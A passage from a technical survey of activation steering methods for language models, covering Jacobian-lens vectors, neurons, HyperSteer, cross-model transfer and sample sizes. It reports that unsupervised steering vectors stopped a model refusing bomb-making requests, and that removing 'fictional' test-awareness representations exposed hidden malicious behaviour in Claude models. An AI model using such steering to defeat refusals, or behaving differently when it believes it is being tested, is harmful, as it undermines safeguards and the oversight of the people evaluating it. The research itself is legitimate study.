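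The calculation uses a matrix like the J discussed earlier, which here converts a small change in an activation into a change in the final layer. The method averages this matrix, called the Jacobian, over many positions in 1,000 prompts that resemble ordinary training text. Below, J stands for the average. The model already has a vector u for each token in its vocabulary, which it multiplies with the final activation to get that token's score. Leaving aside a rescaling step, the token's score for an earlier activation h is then

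u·Jh

and the direction in h that raises this score fastest is

v = Jᵀu

which gives one vector per token at each layer. Adding αv raises the token's score by about α‖v‖², on average across contexts. In terms of the previous section, v is the average gradient of the token's score. Using it is like taking the first step towards a one-word target text, averaged over 1,000 unrelated contexts instead of computed for one prompt.

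Makwana (2026), in *Extracting Steering Vectors from the J Space*, tried steering Qwen3-1.7B with vectors derived from a few words related to the target behaviour. The experiments ran on a laptop because Neuronpedia had already published a Jacobian lens for this model. For one behaviour, writing everything in capitals, the baseline was an existing vector obtained by a more resource-intensive method, from a copy of the model fine-tuned to write in capitals.

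The word-based vectors worked well for simple behaviours such as writing in capitals or speaking strangely. They were brittle on complex behaviours that a few words do not capture, and they tended to make the model hallucinate. These results come from a blog post about one small model, but the weakness makes sense because the vector for "honest" makes the model more likely to say "honest", which is different from making it answer honestly. Writing in capitals is easier to produce this way because it consists of using certain tokens.

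Some evidence suggests that word vectors affect more than word choice. Anthropic researchers found that Claude models sometimes represent words such as "fake" and "fictional" internally during tests. Removing these representations sometimes exposed malicious behaviour that the model had not otherwise shown. However, removing a representation that a model already uses may be easier than introducing a behaviour by adding one.

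The lens has other limits as a source of steering vectors. In its basic form it covers only concepts that are a single token, so it has no vector for "reward hacking". It is also suited to steering only in the middle layers, because it gives mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers and reflects the word the model is about to write in the last few.

A better lens may help. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, sort activations into clusters, compute a Jacobian for each, and combine the Jacobians using learned weights that mostly discard the noisy clusters. The result is still one matrix per layer, so it can replace J in the formula above. It revealed intermediate steps in a model's reasoning better than the original lens, but this was a test of reading the model's activations rather than steering them.

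### Single neurons

The model's weights also contain ready-made steering directions. Each layer includes a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block of thousands of neurons. Each neuron computes a number a from the current activation and adds aw to the residual stream, where w is a fixed vector for that neuron. Each neuron therefore already steers the model by a small amount that depends on the context. To use a neuron for activation steering, one adds αw, where α does not depend on the context.

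These vectors come from the model's original training, so they require no dictionary training. Researchers largely gave up on neurons because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Arora, Wu and colleagues argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) that this was too pessimistic, and find that MLP neurons form as sparse a set of features as SAEs do.

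Jasmine Shone and Lisa Dunlap, working in the Anthropic Fellows Program, studied what neurons add to a model's activations as well as what activates them, and published the work in two parts in November 2026. In the first, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, they find that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. For example, one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B responds to both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the Gospel of John, and it adds "John" in both cases.

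An automatic description of when this neuron activates does not mention John, so someone searching the descriptions for that name would miss it. The neuron contributes "John" only when a is negative, so the direction to add is −w. Someone who found the neuron another way might add w by mistake, which would push the model away from "John".

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, therefore choose neurons using three kinds of information:

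- the passages that activate the neuron most
- an automatic description of the neuron
- the words that the Jacobian lens finds in w

A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chooses the neurons without labelled examples. These neurons reportedly steer open-weight models about as well as trained methods do.

The neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but generally better than keyword or similarity searches. Labels therefore seem to help more with detection than with steering.

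### HyperSteer

SAE features, word vectors and neurons all limit the user to directions that already exist. With HyperSteer, which Sun and colleagues introduced in 2025, the user writes an instruction such as "Output using C/C++ programming syntax", and a second neural network turns it into a new vector to add to the steered model's activations.

This second network, or hypernetwork, starts as a copy of the steered model with some of the later layers removed and a small output network attached. Each training step gives the hypernetwork a description, adds the vector it produces to the steered model's activations, and measures the probability the steered model then gives to a sample answer that follows the description. Training updates only the hypernetwork.

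Most of the effort in HyperSteer goes into producing the sample answers. Sun and colleagues trained it on about 16,000 descriptions with 72 instructions each, or roughly 1.15 million examples, and used a language model to write the answers. The descriptions came from the labels of Gemma Scope features, so HyperSteer also depends on the earlier work of training and labelling SAEs.

There are three versions. The first takes only the description as input, so it produces one fixed vector per behaviour, like most other methods in this report. The second also takes the user's prompt. The third takes the description and the steered model's activations on that prompt, which lets it adapt the vector to each request.

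The table compares HyperSteer's results on 500 concepts absent from its training data with other methods' results on 500 concepts from AxBench. The two sets seem about equally hard, since prompting scored 0.762 and 1.091 on the HyperSteer set and 0.731 and 1.075 on the AxBench set.

| Method | Used examples of the test concepts | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | No | 0.762 | 1.091 |
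| HyperSteer, reads activations | No | 0.608 | 0.934 |
| HyperSteer, reads prompt | No | 0.480 | 0.760 |
| HyperSteer, fixed vector | No | 0.373 | 0.633 |
| ReFT-r1 | Yes | 0.509 | 0.630 |
| Mean difference | Yes | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| SAE feature | No | 0.151 | 0.191 |

The best version outscored ReFT-r1 without using any examples of the concepts. Part of its lead comes from adapting to each prompt, which ReFT-r1's fixed vector cannot do. The fixed-vector version is a fairer comparison, and it scored lower than ReFT-r1 on the smaller model and about the same on the larger one. This is still a strong result for a method that uses no examples of the concept, and it is about twice the mean difference's score on both models.

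The best version scored 0.742 and 1.091 on concepts included in its training, about level with prompting. The gap between these concepts and unseen ones is therefore around 0.15 on both models.

Sun and colleagues trained versions on anywhere from 10 descriptions to the full 16,000. Each doubling of the number of descriptions improved performance on unseen concepts by roughly the same amount, so going from 8,000 to 16,000 helps about as much as going from 10 to 20 but requires 800 times as many new descriptions. The best version overtook ReFT-r1 when trained on the full set, so someone who could get only a few hundred descriptions would do better to collect examples of the one concept they want.

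The "unseen" test concepts came from the same list of SAE labels as the training concepts, and most are topics or kinds of text, so the results don't show that HyperSteer can turn "be less sycophantic" into a good vector. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the SAE labels limit the quality of their concepts and suggest collecting harder concepts from people.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one network to describe activations in words and another to rebuild the activations from the descriptions. The second network could in principle supply steering vectors without sample answers. A researcher would write two descriptions that differ only in the behaviour, use the network to rebuild an activation from each, and subtract one activation from the other.

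### Transfer from other models

A behaviour may already have labelled examples, and vectors computed from them in older models. Those vectors can't be used directly in a new model, because its activations may have a different length, and even if the length is the same, the entries mean different things. In *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations*, Kim and Han (2026) translate vectors between models using 300 ordinary prompts, called anchors, which they run through every model.

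In each model, they subtract the average anchor activation from every anchor's activation and scale the results to length 1, giving a₁, …, a₃₀₀. The transfer then has four steps:

1. In each source model, compute a mean-difference vector v from 100 labelled pairs and scale it to length 1.
2. Describe v by how closely it lines up with each anchor, as the list of 300 numbers a₁·v, …, a₃₀₀·v.
3. Average these lists over the source models to get c₁, …, c₃₀₀.
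4. In the new model, where the same anchors have activations a'₁, …, a'₃₀₀, compute c₁a'₁ + … + c₃₀₀a'₃₀₀ and scale it to length 1.

For example, suppose there is one source model, its anchors are (1,0), (−1,0), (0,1) and (0,−1), and the behaviour's vector is (1,0). The list is then (1, −1, 0, 0). Suppose the new model's activations have three entries and its anchors are (0,1,0), (0,−1,0), (0,0,1) and (0,0,−1). Step 4 then gives (0,1,0) − (0,−1,0) = (0,2,0), which scales to (0,1,0). The vector points towards the first anchor in both models.

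This works only if the models arrange the anchors and the behaviour in similar ways. Kim and Han tested five models on ten distinctions, including refusal, sentiment and sycophancy. The lists for the same distinction had an average cosine similarity of 0.79 among Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi, but only 0.19 between Gemma and the other four. Some of Gemma's lists pointed the opposite way.

The main steering test treated Mistral 7B as the new model and the other four as sources. On prompts like those used for extraction, the refusal rate was 22 percentage points higher at a steering strength of +5 (towards refusal) than at −5 (away from it). On two other sets of prompts, it was 43 and 46 points higher. These figures compare the two extremes, so the change from the unsteered model is smaller. Random vectors had almost no effect, and the transferred vector sometimes produced more refusals than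 one computed from labelled examples in Mistral itself. Sentiment and emotion also moved in the intended direction. For social bias, stronger steering did not consistently produce a larger effect, but the same was true of Mistral's own vectors.

The anchors also restrict which vectors can transfer. Three hundred centred activations span at most 299 dimensions, while Mistral's activations have 4,096, so step 4 loses any part of the behaviour's direction outside those 299. Kim and Han found that 75 anchors, or only two source models, were enough to detect the behaviours in a new model with nearly full accuracy, but they did not show the same for steering.

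The new model may also need some labels. Kim and Han chose each model's layer by how closely its vectors agreed with those of other models, and calculating this for the new model would require its own labelled examples. The agreement was fairly stable across the middle layers, so a reasonable guess at the layer might work nearly as well. A bigger problem is that the new model may be an outlier like Gemma. This can't be clearly detected from the anchors alone, so someone would have to test the steered model on the behaviour.

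### Searching first and labelling afterwards

Unsupervised search starts without even the name of a behaviour. Andrew Mack and Alex Turner proposed it in 2024 as a way to discover behaviours that a model does not normally show. They take a prompt, add a vector v at an early layer, and adjust v to change the activations at a later layer as much as possible. In its simplest form, the search maximises

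‖z₁(v) − z₁(0)‖² + … + ‖z_T(v) − z_T(0)‖² subject to ‖v‖ = R

Here z_t(v) is the later activation at token t when v is added, and z_t(0) is the same activation without steering. The idea is that most directions have little effect on later layers, so one with a large effect probably activates something the model has learned to do. Each new vector must be perpendicular to the earlier ones, so that the search finds vectors with a variety of effects. The length R needs tuning, as the steering strength does in other methods.

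A person then reads what the model writes with each vector and decides what the vector does. Mack and Turner trained vectors on a single request for bomb-making instructions, which a Qwen chat model normally refused. Several vectors stopped the refusal. With some of them, the model gave real-world advice, and with others it treated the request as part of a fantasy game. The search objective scores both kinds of vector equally, so a person has to read the answers to tell them apart.

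A cruder version of the same idea is to steer single neurons, which are few enough that all of them can be tried. The *Neuron Persona Library* (2026) pushed each of Qwen3-8B's 442,368 MLP neurons up and then down while asking the model "Who are you?" In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, about 4%, the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI.

Claude Haiku 5.5 labelled the replies because there were too many to label by hand, and no person has checked its labels. The results also cover only one question, "Who are you?", and a neuron that changes the model's answer to it may do something else on other prompts. The replies are not perfectly repeatable either. In a rerun of 580 clear personas with the prompts batched in three different ways, 536 reappeared.

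Both kinds of search work well for exploring what a model can be made to do, but much less well for finding a particular behaviour. That behaviour may never turn up, and a person or a judge model has to go through the outputs to recognise it.

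## How many examples a steering vector needs

Most people who want to steer a model will still start from labelled examples, and researchers have used anything from one pair to a thousand. How many are enough depends on whether the goal is a vector whose direction would barely change with more data, one that noticeably changes the model's behaviour, or one that does so without much damage to the model's other abilities.

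The calculations below apply to mean-difference vectors. A single example can be enough for a vector optimised against a target text, because optimisation directly measures the vector's effect on the output.

### The sampling error of a mean difference

Suppose someone collects n contrastive pairs and writes the activation difference for pair i as

dᵢ = μ + eᵢ

Here μ is the mean difference that unlimited data of the same kind would give, and eᵢ is the pair's departure from it. Averaging the pairs gives the steering vector

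v = μ + ē

where ē is the average departure. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the differences. Its trace, tr(Σ), adds up the variances of all the entries, so it equals the average squared length of eᵢ. If the pairs are independent, their departures partly cancel, and the average squared length of ē is only tr(Σ)/n.

With thousands of dimensions, a random error is usually almost perpendicular to μ, unless the scatter is concentrated in a few directions. So μ and ē form the short sides of a right-angled triangle, with v as the long side:

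‖v‖² ≈ ‖μ‖² + tr(Σ)/n

The cosine similarity between v and μ is the length of μ divided by the length of v:

cos(v, μ) ≈ 1/√(1 + tr(Σ)/(n‖μ‖²))

The ratio R = tr(Σ)/‖μ‖² compares the total variance of the differences with the squared length of their mean. The table gives the cosine for three values of R.

| Pairs | R = 10 | R = 30 | R = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
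| 30 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.48 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| 300 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.95 |

Solving for n gives about 4.3R pairs for a cosine of 0.9 and about 9.3R for a cosine of 0.95. A behaviour with twice the R therefore needs twice as many examples. Scattered differences require more examples because each one is mostly noise, which only averaging removes, whereas each difference is already a fair estimate of μ when they mostly agree.

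The scatter in activation differences matters only relative to the size of the shift. In Braun's data, the most steerable behaviours had longer and more variable activation differences than the others, but their steering vectors were longer by an even larger factor.

The formula also shows that v contains all of μ on average, however few examples are used, and that more data only shrinks the error added to μ. With R = 30, the error is about 5.5 times as long as μ for one pair, 1.7 times for 10 pairs and 0.55 times for 100. A vector from ten pairs can therefore change the behaviour and still be a poor vector, because it pushes the model in the right direction but pushes it harder in an irrelevant one.

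### What counts as an example

The n in the formula is the number of independent examples, which can be far smaller than the total. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, made 100 positive examples for each behaviour by combining five prompts with 20 questions. The effects of any quirks in the prompts' wording therefore average out over only five prompts, and adding more questions would not reduce them.

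If the positive and negative sets are not paired, each contributes its own error, and the squared length of ē is on average

tr(Σ⁺)/n + tr(Σ⁻)/m

for n positive and m negative examples. Suppose the two sets are equally scattered and someone has 20 examples of each. Even an unlimited supply of extra negatives would only halve this sum, because the 20 positives would still contribute as much error as before.

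Matched prompts reduce this error. If the shared prompt accounts for 80% of the variance in each set and cancels in the subtraction, matched pairs need only a fifth as many examples as unmatched ones. The true share will differ between behaviours.

Careful design of the contrastive pairs can also remove error without more data. For example, the difference between the two answer letters contributes +w to some pairs and −w to others, depending on which letter marks the positive answer. Assigning the letters at random across n pairs leaves an error in the mean with an average squared length of ‖w‖²/n. Putting exactly half of the positive answers under each letter cancels this error completely.

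### A test on artificial data

Nobody knows the true μ in a real model, but Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) made artificial activations with a known μ in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*. They built each activation from one target direction and 20 to 120 others, then computed a mean difference from 400 pairs and compared it with the target direction.

They also calculated a signal-to-noise ratio, ‖v‖²/(tr(Σ⁺) + tr(Σ⁻)), which is roughly 1/R for unpaired sets of equal size. Over 6,000 runs, this ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the cosine similarity between the mean difference and the target. The formula predicts a close relationship because every run used the same number of pairs. Within individual configurations, the median correlation was 0.92. The ratio had almost no correlation with how much the artificial directions overlapped.

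Small samples make estimates of R too low, because the squared length of v includes the error as well as μ. With ten pairs and a true R of 30, v² is on average four times μ², so the naive estimate of R is about 7.5. That estimate implies that 70 pairs are enough for a cosine of 0.95, when the correct number is about 280.

### When the direction settles

Braun measured how quickly a steering vector's direction stabilises as pairs are added, using Llama 2 7B Chat and 36 behaviours from the model-written evaluations. For each behaviour, Braun computed a reference vector from 500 pairs at layer 13, then drew random subsets of 15 to 150 of these pairs, in steps of 15. Braun computed a vector from each subset and measured its cosine similarity to the reference, with 25 trials per subset size.

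For most behaviours, the similarity was above 0.9 at 100 pairs and above 0.95 at 150. Braun concluded that about 150 pairs are enough for a stable vector in most cases, but used 250 in later experiments to be safe. In a second run with 10 to 100 pairs, the vectors for the most steerable behaviours generally settled fastest, as would be expected if their differences agree more closely in direction.

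These figures are slightly too high because every subset came from the same 500 pairs as the reference, so the two vectors shared some of their error. Allowing for the overlap, the formula predicts a measured cosine of

√((1 + R/500)/(1 + R/n))

At R = 30 and n = 100, this gives 0.90, while the cosine with the true μ is 0.88. At R = 100 the two values are 0.77 and 0.71, so the overlap inflates the measured cosine most for the most scattered behaviours. A measured cosine of 0.95 at 150 pairs implies an R of about 24 and a true cosine of about 0.93. Braun's conclusion therefore still holds after the correction for most of the 36 behaviours.

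Someone without 500 pairs can run a similar check by splitting their data into random halves and computing a vector from each. The halves share no examples, so their errors are independent. If the cosine between the two vectors is s, the cosine between μ and the vector from all the data is approximately

√(2s/(1 + s))

With 100 pairs and R = 30, the cosine between the vectors from the two halves would be only about 0.63, but the cosine between the full vector and μ would be 0.88. Averaging over several random splits makes the estimate steadier.

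A stable direction can still be wrong, because μ itself includes any consistent imbalance between the two sets.

### When the behaviour changes

Useful steering may not require a very accurate direction. Ong and colleagues used only about 50 pairs per behaviour, which gives a cosine of 0.79 at R = 30, yet most of their vectors reliably shifted the intended behaviour.

Hao, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering*, tested the effect of sample size directly. They used pairs from the model-written evaluations to steer the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3 towards personality traits, political bias and safety-related behaviours such as power-seeking. On held-out questions, they measured how much more often the model chose the answer matching the behaviour.

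Vectors made from 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the training data performed almost identically. Since 20% was already 160 examples, Hao and colleagues also tried much smaller sets, with sizes from the Fibonacci sequence (1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on). They put the point of diminishing returns at about 80 examples in one part of the paper and about 100 elsewhere, but the nearest sizes in the sequence are 55, 89 and 144, so the difference means little.

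Their curves average over all the behaviours, whose best improvements varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points in both models. A scattered behaviour could still be improving at 160 examples without much effect on the average. A curve can also flatten because the model has little room left to improve. Hao and colleagues point out that a model that is already honest on 95% of questions can gain at most five points.

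In *VSPO*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a similar number for a change in writing style. The VSPO training method uses steered answers to teach a model a behaviour, so it needs a good steering vector first. To make one for expert-level explanations, they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite a small Qwen model's correct answers in both an expert and an elementary style, and kept only the pairs in which both versions were still correct.

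The expertise score rose quickly at first and then levelled off. Zhang and colleagues put the turning point at 100 to 150 pairs in the caption to their graph but at 20 to 50 in the text. Either figure applies only to this behaviour, which is probably an easy case because an expert style affects nearly every sentence. They used 200 pairs, a sensible margin when examples are easy to produce. They estimate that the whole set took about as much work as rewriting the answers from a single training step.

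Results for sycophancy suggest that 50 pairs can be too few. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Steering through Sparse Autoencoder-Based Vector Refinement*, steered Llama 3 8B with vectors from 10, 50 and 1,000 examples, and the mean-difference vectors improved with each increase. They tested no sizes between 50 and 1,000, so most of the improvement after 50 could have come by 150.

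To see what a small sample puts into a vector, they also took 50 pairs for each of five behaviours and listed the SAE features that were more active on the positive examples than on the negative ones. They then used GPT-4o-mini to classify each feature as relevant or irrelevant to the behaviour, based on its description. On average, 104 out of about 112 were irrelevant. For myopic reward, these included features for numerical values and expressions of gratitude. The counts show how many accidental differences survive averaging over 50 pairs, but they are unweighted, so they do not show that over 90% of the vector's length was noise.

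Wang and colleagues tried to correct the vector instead of collecting more data:

1. Subtract a weighted average of the irrelevant features' directions.
2. Search the SAE's descriptions for relevant features that the examples missed.
3. Add the average direction of those features.

The average success rate on free-text questions was 37.6% without steering, 45.6% with the ordinary mean difference and 56.4% with the corrected vector. Adding the missing features helped more than removing the irrelevant ones. On sycophancy, the corrected vector did as well with 10 examples as the ordinary mean difference did with 1,000.

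This probably overstates the saving. The corrected vector has three strengths and a feature count to tune, and Wang and colleagues tuned them for each behaviour. For corrigibility, results ranged from 86% to 98% across 25 combinations of two of the strengths, and the reported 98% is the best of these. The method also needs an SAE with good feature descriptions, so it relies on other people's earlier work instead of labelled examples.

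### Damage and steering strength

Hao and colleagues measured side effects by giving the steered models MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The table shows the average change in score from the unsteered model, in per cent, at a steering strength of 2.

| Examples | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −30.7 | −60.0 |
| 2 | −8.9 | −31.6 |
| 3 | −4.8 | −17.3 |
| 5 | 3.2 | −9.0 |
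| 8 | 3.3 | −12.4 |
| 13 | 3.6 | −9.3 |
| 21 | 2.1 | −13.8 |
| 34 | 3.4 | −8.4 |
| 55 | 3.2 | −7.4 |
| 89 | 3.7 | −8.4 |

Vectors made from one to three examples did by far the most damage. The positive figures for the 8B model appear to be correct, although the table otherwise shows losses. Hao and colleagues name 89 examples as the best size for this model, which makes sense only if 3.7 is a small gain and not a loss missing its minus sign.

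Tiny samples do some of their damage by making the steering too strong. Hao and colleagues add the vector without rescaling it, and a smaller sample gives a longer vector. At R = 30, a vector from one pair is about 5.6 times as long as μ, and a vector from 89 pairs is about 1.2 times as long. A strength of 2 is therefore a much larger push in the first row than in the last. Lowering the strength would reduce the damage, but it would also weaken the useful part of the vector by the same factor.

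For the 70B model, most of the improvement came with the first five examples, after which the loss varied between 7% and 14% with no clear trend. Avoiding the worst damage therefore took far fewer examples than the direction would have needed to settle for a typical behaviour, but some damage remained at every sample size. Hao and colleagues also found that steering at a strength of 1 made the 8B model's normal answers less likely on almost every topic. More examples remove the random error from a vector, but adding μ itself can also harm the model.

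They conclude that larger models resist this kind of damage better, since the 70B model's text stayed coherent at higher steering strengths. But the 70B model's MMLU score dropped more at every sample size.

The formula suggests how sample size should affect the choice of strength. At strength α, the random error added to the activations has a length of about

α‖μ‖√(R/n)

If a model can tolerate only a fixed amount of this error, the highest usable strength α grows in proportion to √n. Ten times as many examples would allow α to be about three times as high, until the damage from μ itself becomes the limit.

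Bas and Novak varied the number of examples used to make steering vectors for Llama 3.1 8B and tested the vectors at strengths from 1 to 10, with GPT-4.1 scoring how clearly the answers showed the trait. Vectors from small sets worked best at low strengths. Vectors from larger sets kept improving as the strength rose, and the text stayed coherent at higher strengths than it did with small sets. They conclude that about 10 examples capture the direction and that 100 or more allow stronger steering. They tested many behaviours but plot the results for only one, a "vegan" persona, so it is hard to tell how consistent the pattern was.

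They were surprised that the difference between the positive and negative activations shrank as they added examples, even though steering improved. The formula also predicts this. At R = 30, the vector's expected length falls from about twice that of μ with 10 pairs to 1.1 times with 100, because the error shrinks.

A strength chosen for a vector from 20 examples will usually be wrong for one from 200, so anyone who collects more data should tune the strength again. For the same reason, comparing sample sizes at one fixed strength, as in the MMLU test, can make small samples look worse than they would at their own best strength.

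### New kinds of prompt

All of these estimates assume that the model will face prompts like those in the extraction data. Hao and colleagues also tested their vectors on 540 new questions that DeepSeek R1 wrote to resemble real requests. The questions covered nine behaviours; half offered two options and half were open-ended. Llama 3 70B rated each answer for the behaviour and for coherence, and the final score was the product of the two ratings.

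Steering had no clear effect on these questions in either model. The vectors built from many multiple-choice examples were no better at producing the behaviour than vectors built from a single pair of written descriptions, but they damaged coherence less. The two kinds of vector also came from different kinds of text, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of sample size.

The evidence for this failure is weaker than the evidence on familiar questions. Hao and colleagues did not check the ratings against human judgement, and because their measure multiplies two scores, a loss of coherence can hide a change in behaviour. Other vectors extracted from multiple-choice questions, including Panickssery and colleagues' vectors for myopic reward and corrigibility, have changed free-text answers. Wang and colleagues also extracted vectors from multiple-choice questions and tested them on open-ended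 ones, and they found that more examples helped. Transfer probably depends on the behaviour and on how much the new prompts differ from those used to extract the vector.

The formula explains why more data may not help when the gap is large. Let μ′ be the true mean difference for the new kind of prompt. If the sampling error is unrelated to μ′, then

cos(v, μ′) ≈ cos(μ, μ′)/√(1 + R/n)

The result cannot exceed cos(μ, μ′), however large n becomes. Suppose this cosine is 0.5 and R is 30 for both kinds of prompt. Then 100 pairs of the old kind give a cosine of 0.44 with μ′ and 1,000 give 0.49, while 10 pairs of the new kind give 0.50.

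## The form and source of the examples

More examples bring a steering vector closer to the true mean difference between the positive and negative sets, but the form and source of the examples determine what that difference contains. Anyone collecting pairs must decide how the behaviour appears in each text and where to read the activation. The table shows four ways to turn the earlier question (10 dollars now or 100 dollars in a week) into a contrastive pair for myopic reward.

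| Form | Positive example | Negative example | Where to read the activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer letter | The question, then "(B" | The question, then "(A" | At the letter |
| Instruction | "Prefer immediate rewards", then the question | "Be patient", then the question | At the last token of the prompt |
| Demonstrations | Five other questions with impatient answers, then the question | The same with patient answers | At the last token of the prompt |
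| Written answer | The question, then an impatient answer in full sentences | The question, then a patient answer | At the last token, or averaged over the text |

### Seven prompt types

*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) compared combinations of the first three forms, and Braun's thesis extends the analysis. An answer letter, an instruction and five demonstrations can each be included or left out, which gives eight combinations. Leaving out all three makes the positive and negative prompts identical, so seven prompt types remain.

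For each of 36 behaviours, the study computed one vector per prompt type from 250 examples, using Llama 2 7B Chat. It tested each vector on 500 other multiple-choice questions, with no instruction or demonstrations. The margin on a question is the model's output score for the answer that shows the behaviour minus its score for the other answer. The effect of steering is the change in this margin when the vector is added, and the question is anti-steerable if the change is negative.

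All seven prompt types had a positive effect on average, and none was clearly the best. Between 29% and 43% of questions were anti-steerable, depending on the prompt type. The choice of behaviour mattered much more than the prompt type. For the six most steerable behaviours, the average effect was between 2.12 and 3.15, and 9.5% to 22.5% of questions were anti-steerable. For the six least steerable behaviours, about half of the questions were anti-steerable, and some prompt types had a negative average effect.

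The vectors themselves differed considerably. Cosine similarities between prompt types ranged from 0.07 to 0.86:

- The three types that combine an answer letter with an instruction, demonstrations or both gave the most similar vectors, at 0.61 to 0.86.
- The three types without an answer letter gave similarities of 0.32 to 0.44.
- The lowest similarities were between a type with the letter and one without it. Braun suggests that choosing an answer and working out what comes after it require different computations.

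Behaviours that were easy to steer with one prompt type were usually easy to steer with the others, and many of the correlations between prompt types across behaviours exceeded 0.8. The correlations across individual questions were much lower, and were often negative for the demonstrations-only type. Changing the prompt type may therefore improve steering on some inputs and worsen it on others.

Instructions appear to greatly reduce the amount of data needed. With an instruction and no answer letter, vectors computed from ten pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the 500-pair vector for most behaviours. Vectors read at answer letters needed about 150 pairs to reach that level. In the previous section's formula, R falls from about 24 to about 1.

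Much of this reduction in data may be illusory. Braun used the same pair of instructions in every example for a behaviour, so the vector stabilises quickly, but it partly captures the difference in wording between those two instructions. Writing several versions of each instruction would reduce this problem.

Braun concludes that unreliable steering comes mainly from how the model represents a behaviour, and that better prompts cannot fix it. The evidence supports this for multiple-choice questions, but it comes from one model, with every vector applied at layer 13. Earlier work had chosen that layer for vectors extracted at the answer letters, and Braun acknowledges that the test format may also favour those vectors.

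### Reading before or after the behaviour

*Where Steering Signals Come From* (Ye, Ran and colleagues, 2026) found that the choice of text and token made a large difference in tests of free-text answers. The study steered three models towards 20 targets: 11 topics (such as dogs or coffee), seven styles or moods, refusal, and readable nonsense. The prompts contained an instruction, such as to answer in an emoji-heavy style, followed by an ordinary question. The success rate below is the share of steered answers that showed the target and remained readable, averaged over several ways of computing the vector.

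| Text | Read at the last token | Averaged over all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 0.476 | 0.333 |
| Prompt and answer | 0.248 | 0.426 |
| Answer only | 0.216 | 0.198 |

The answer-only texts gave the weakest vectors, even though they visibly contain the behaviour. Ye and colleagues argue that the activation just before an answer represents what the model is about to do, whereas later activations partly record what the text already contains. A record of past emojis may be easy to detect but of little use for producing new ones.

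Reading the texts with both prompt and answer at the last token also worked badly, even though they include the instruction. This supports the explanation based on timing over the possibility that the answer-only texts scored low because they lack the instruction. The ranking was not the same in every model. On Qwen2.5 7B, averaging over the prompt and answer scored 0.527, slightly above the 0.506 for the last prompt token.

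In a further test, the texts stopped partway through an answer, just before the target. For dogs, one text ended with "Mornings feel easier when I see my". Putting an instruction and three demonstrations before such an unfinished answer gave the best results in all three models.

Ye and colleagues then subtracted the activation for the same ending without the material that sets up the target. This removes the parts of the activation that come from the question and the unfinished sentence, and the resulting vectors worked better than ordinary contrastive vectors. The method also suits behaviours with no clear opposite, because it doesn't require examples of one.

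These results seem to conflict with the seven-prompt comparison, where including the answer made little difference. The length of the answer may explain this. A multiple-choice answer is a single letter, so activations read at that letter are still close to the moment of choice, while the last token of a written answer comes after the behaviour is over. Ye and colleagues also report the best result over many layers and strengths for each condition, so their figures show what each kind of text can achieve after extensive tuning.

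Their conclusion also differs from that of an earlier study of persona traits by Runjin Chen and colleagues, so the best reading position may depend on the behaviour. The last prompt token is a sensible first choice when the prompts call for the behaviour. For someone working from finished answers, it still helps to keep the prompts that produced them, because averaging activations over both prompts and answers did about twice as well as averaging over the answers alone.

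### How answer letters leak into a vector

As described earlier, a vector read at answer letters also picks up the difference between the letters, unless the behaviour appears equally often under each. Let w be the average activation at the letter B minus the average at the letter A. If the behaviour is under B in a share p of the pairs, the letters contribute

pw − (1 − p)w = (2p − 1)w

to the steering vector. With p = 1, the vector contains all of w and pushes the model towards B whatever the question. With p = 0.6, it still contains a fifth of w.

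The same applies to "Yes" and "No". In many of the model-written evaluations, the model is asked whether it agrees with a statement. If "Yes" were always the answer that showed the behaviour, the vector would also push the model towards agreeing in general, so Tan and colleagues balanced these words too.

Balancing is still necessary when the answer letter is left out. An instruction that makes the model favour the impatient answer also makes it favour that answer's letter, and the activation at the end of the prompt may already reflect the preference for that letter. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) gives some evidence from models that write multiple-choice questions. It took activations from the question text, before any answer option appeared, and grouped them by where the correct answer would go. The difference between two group means gave a vector that shifted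 activations from one answer position towards the other.

The test questions also need balancing, because Tan and colleagues found position bias even when the extraction data was balanced. For example, one corrigibility vector worked better when the desired answer was B, while a self-awareness vector worked better when it was A. Vectors also tended to work better when the desired answer was "Yes" than when it was "No". For some behaviours, these two factors explained a large part of the variation between questions. If most of the desired answers in a test were under the letter for which a vector works better, the test would overstate the vector's reliability.

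### Examples from the model's own training data

Free-text examples avoid the problem of answer letters, but researchers still have to choose a source for them. *Genesis Steering* (Bodin, Aubinais et al., 2026) proposes using examples from the model's own fine-tuning data, since these helped to shape the behaviour. The paper tests this on refusal with Tülu-3-8B, whose fine-tuning data is public. As a control, it uses Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which has the same base model but is not known to have trained on any of the datasets in the test.

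Each of seven datasets supplied 128 requests with refusals and 128 with compliant answers. Bodin and colleagues computed a vector by taking the difference between the two sets' mean activations at the last prompt token, so the responses only determined which set each request belonged to.

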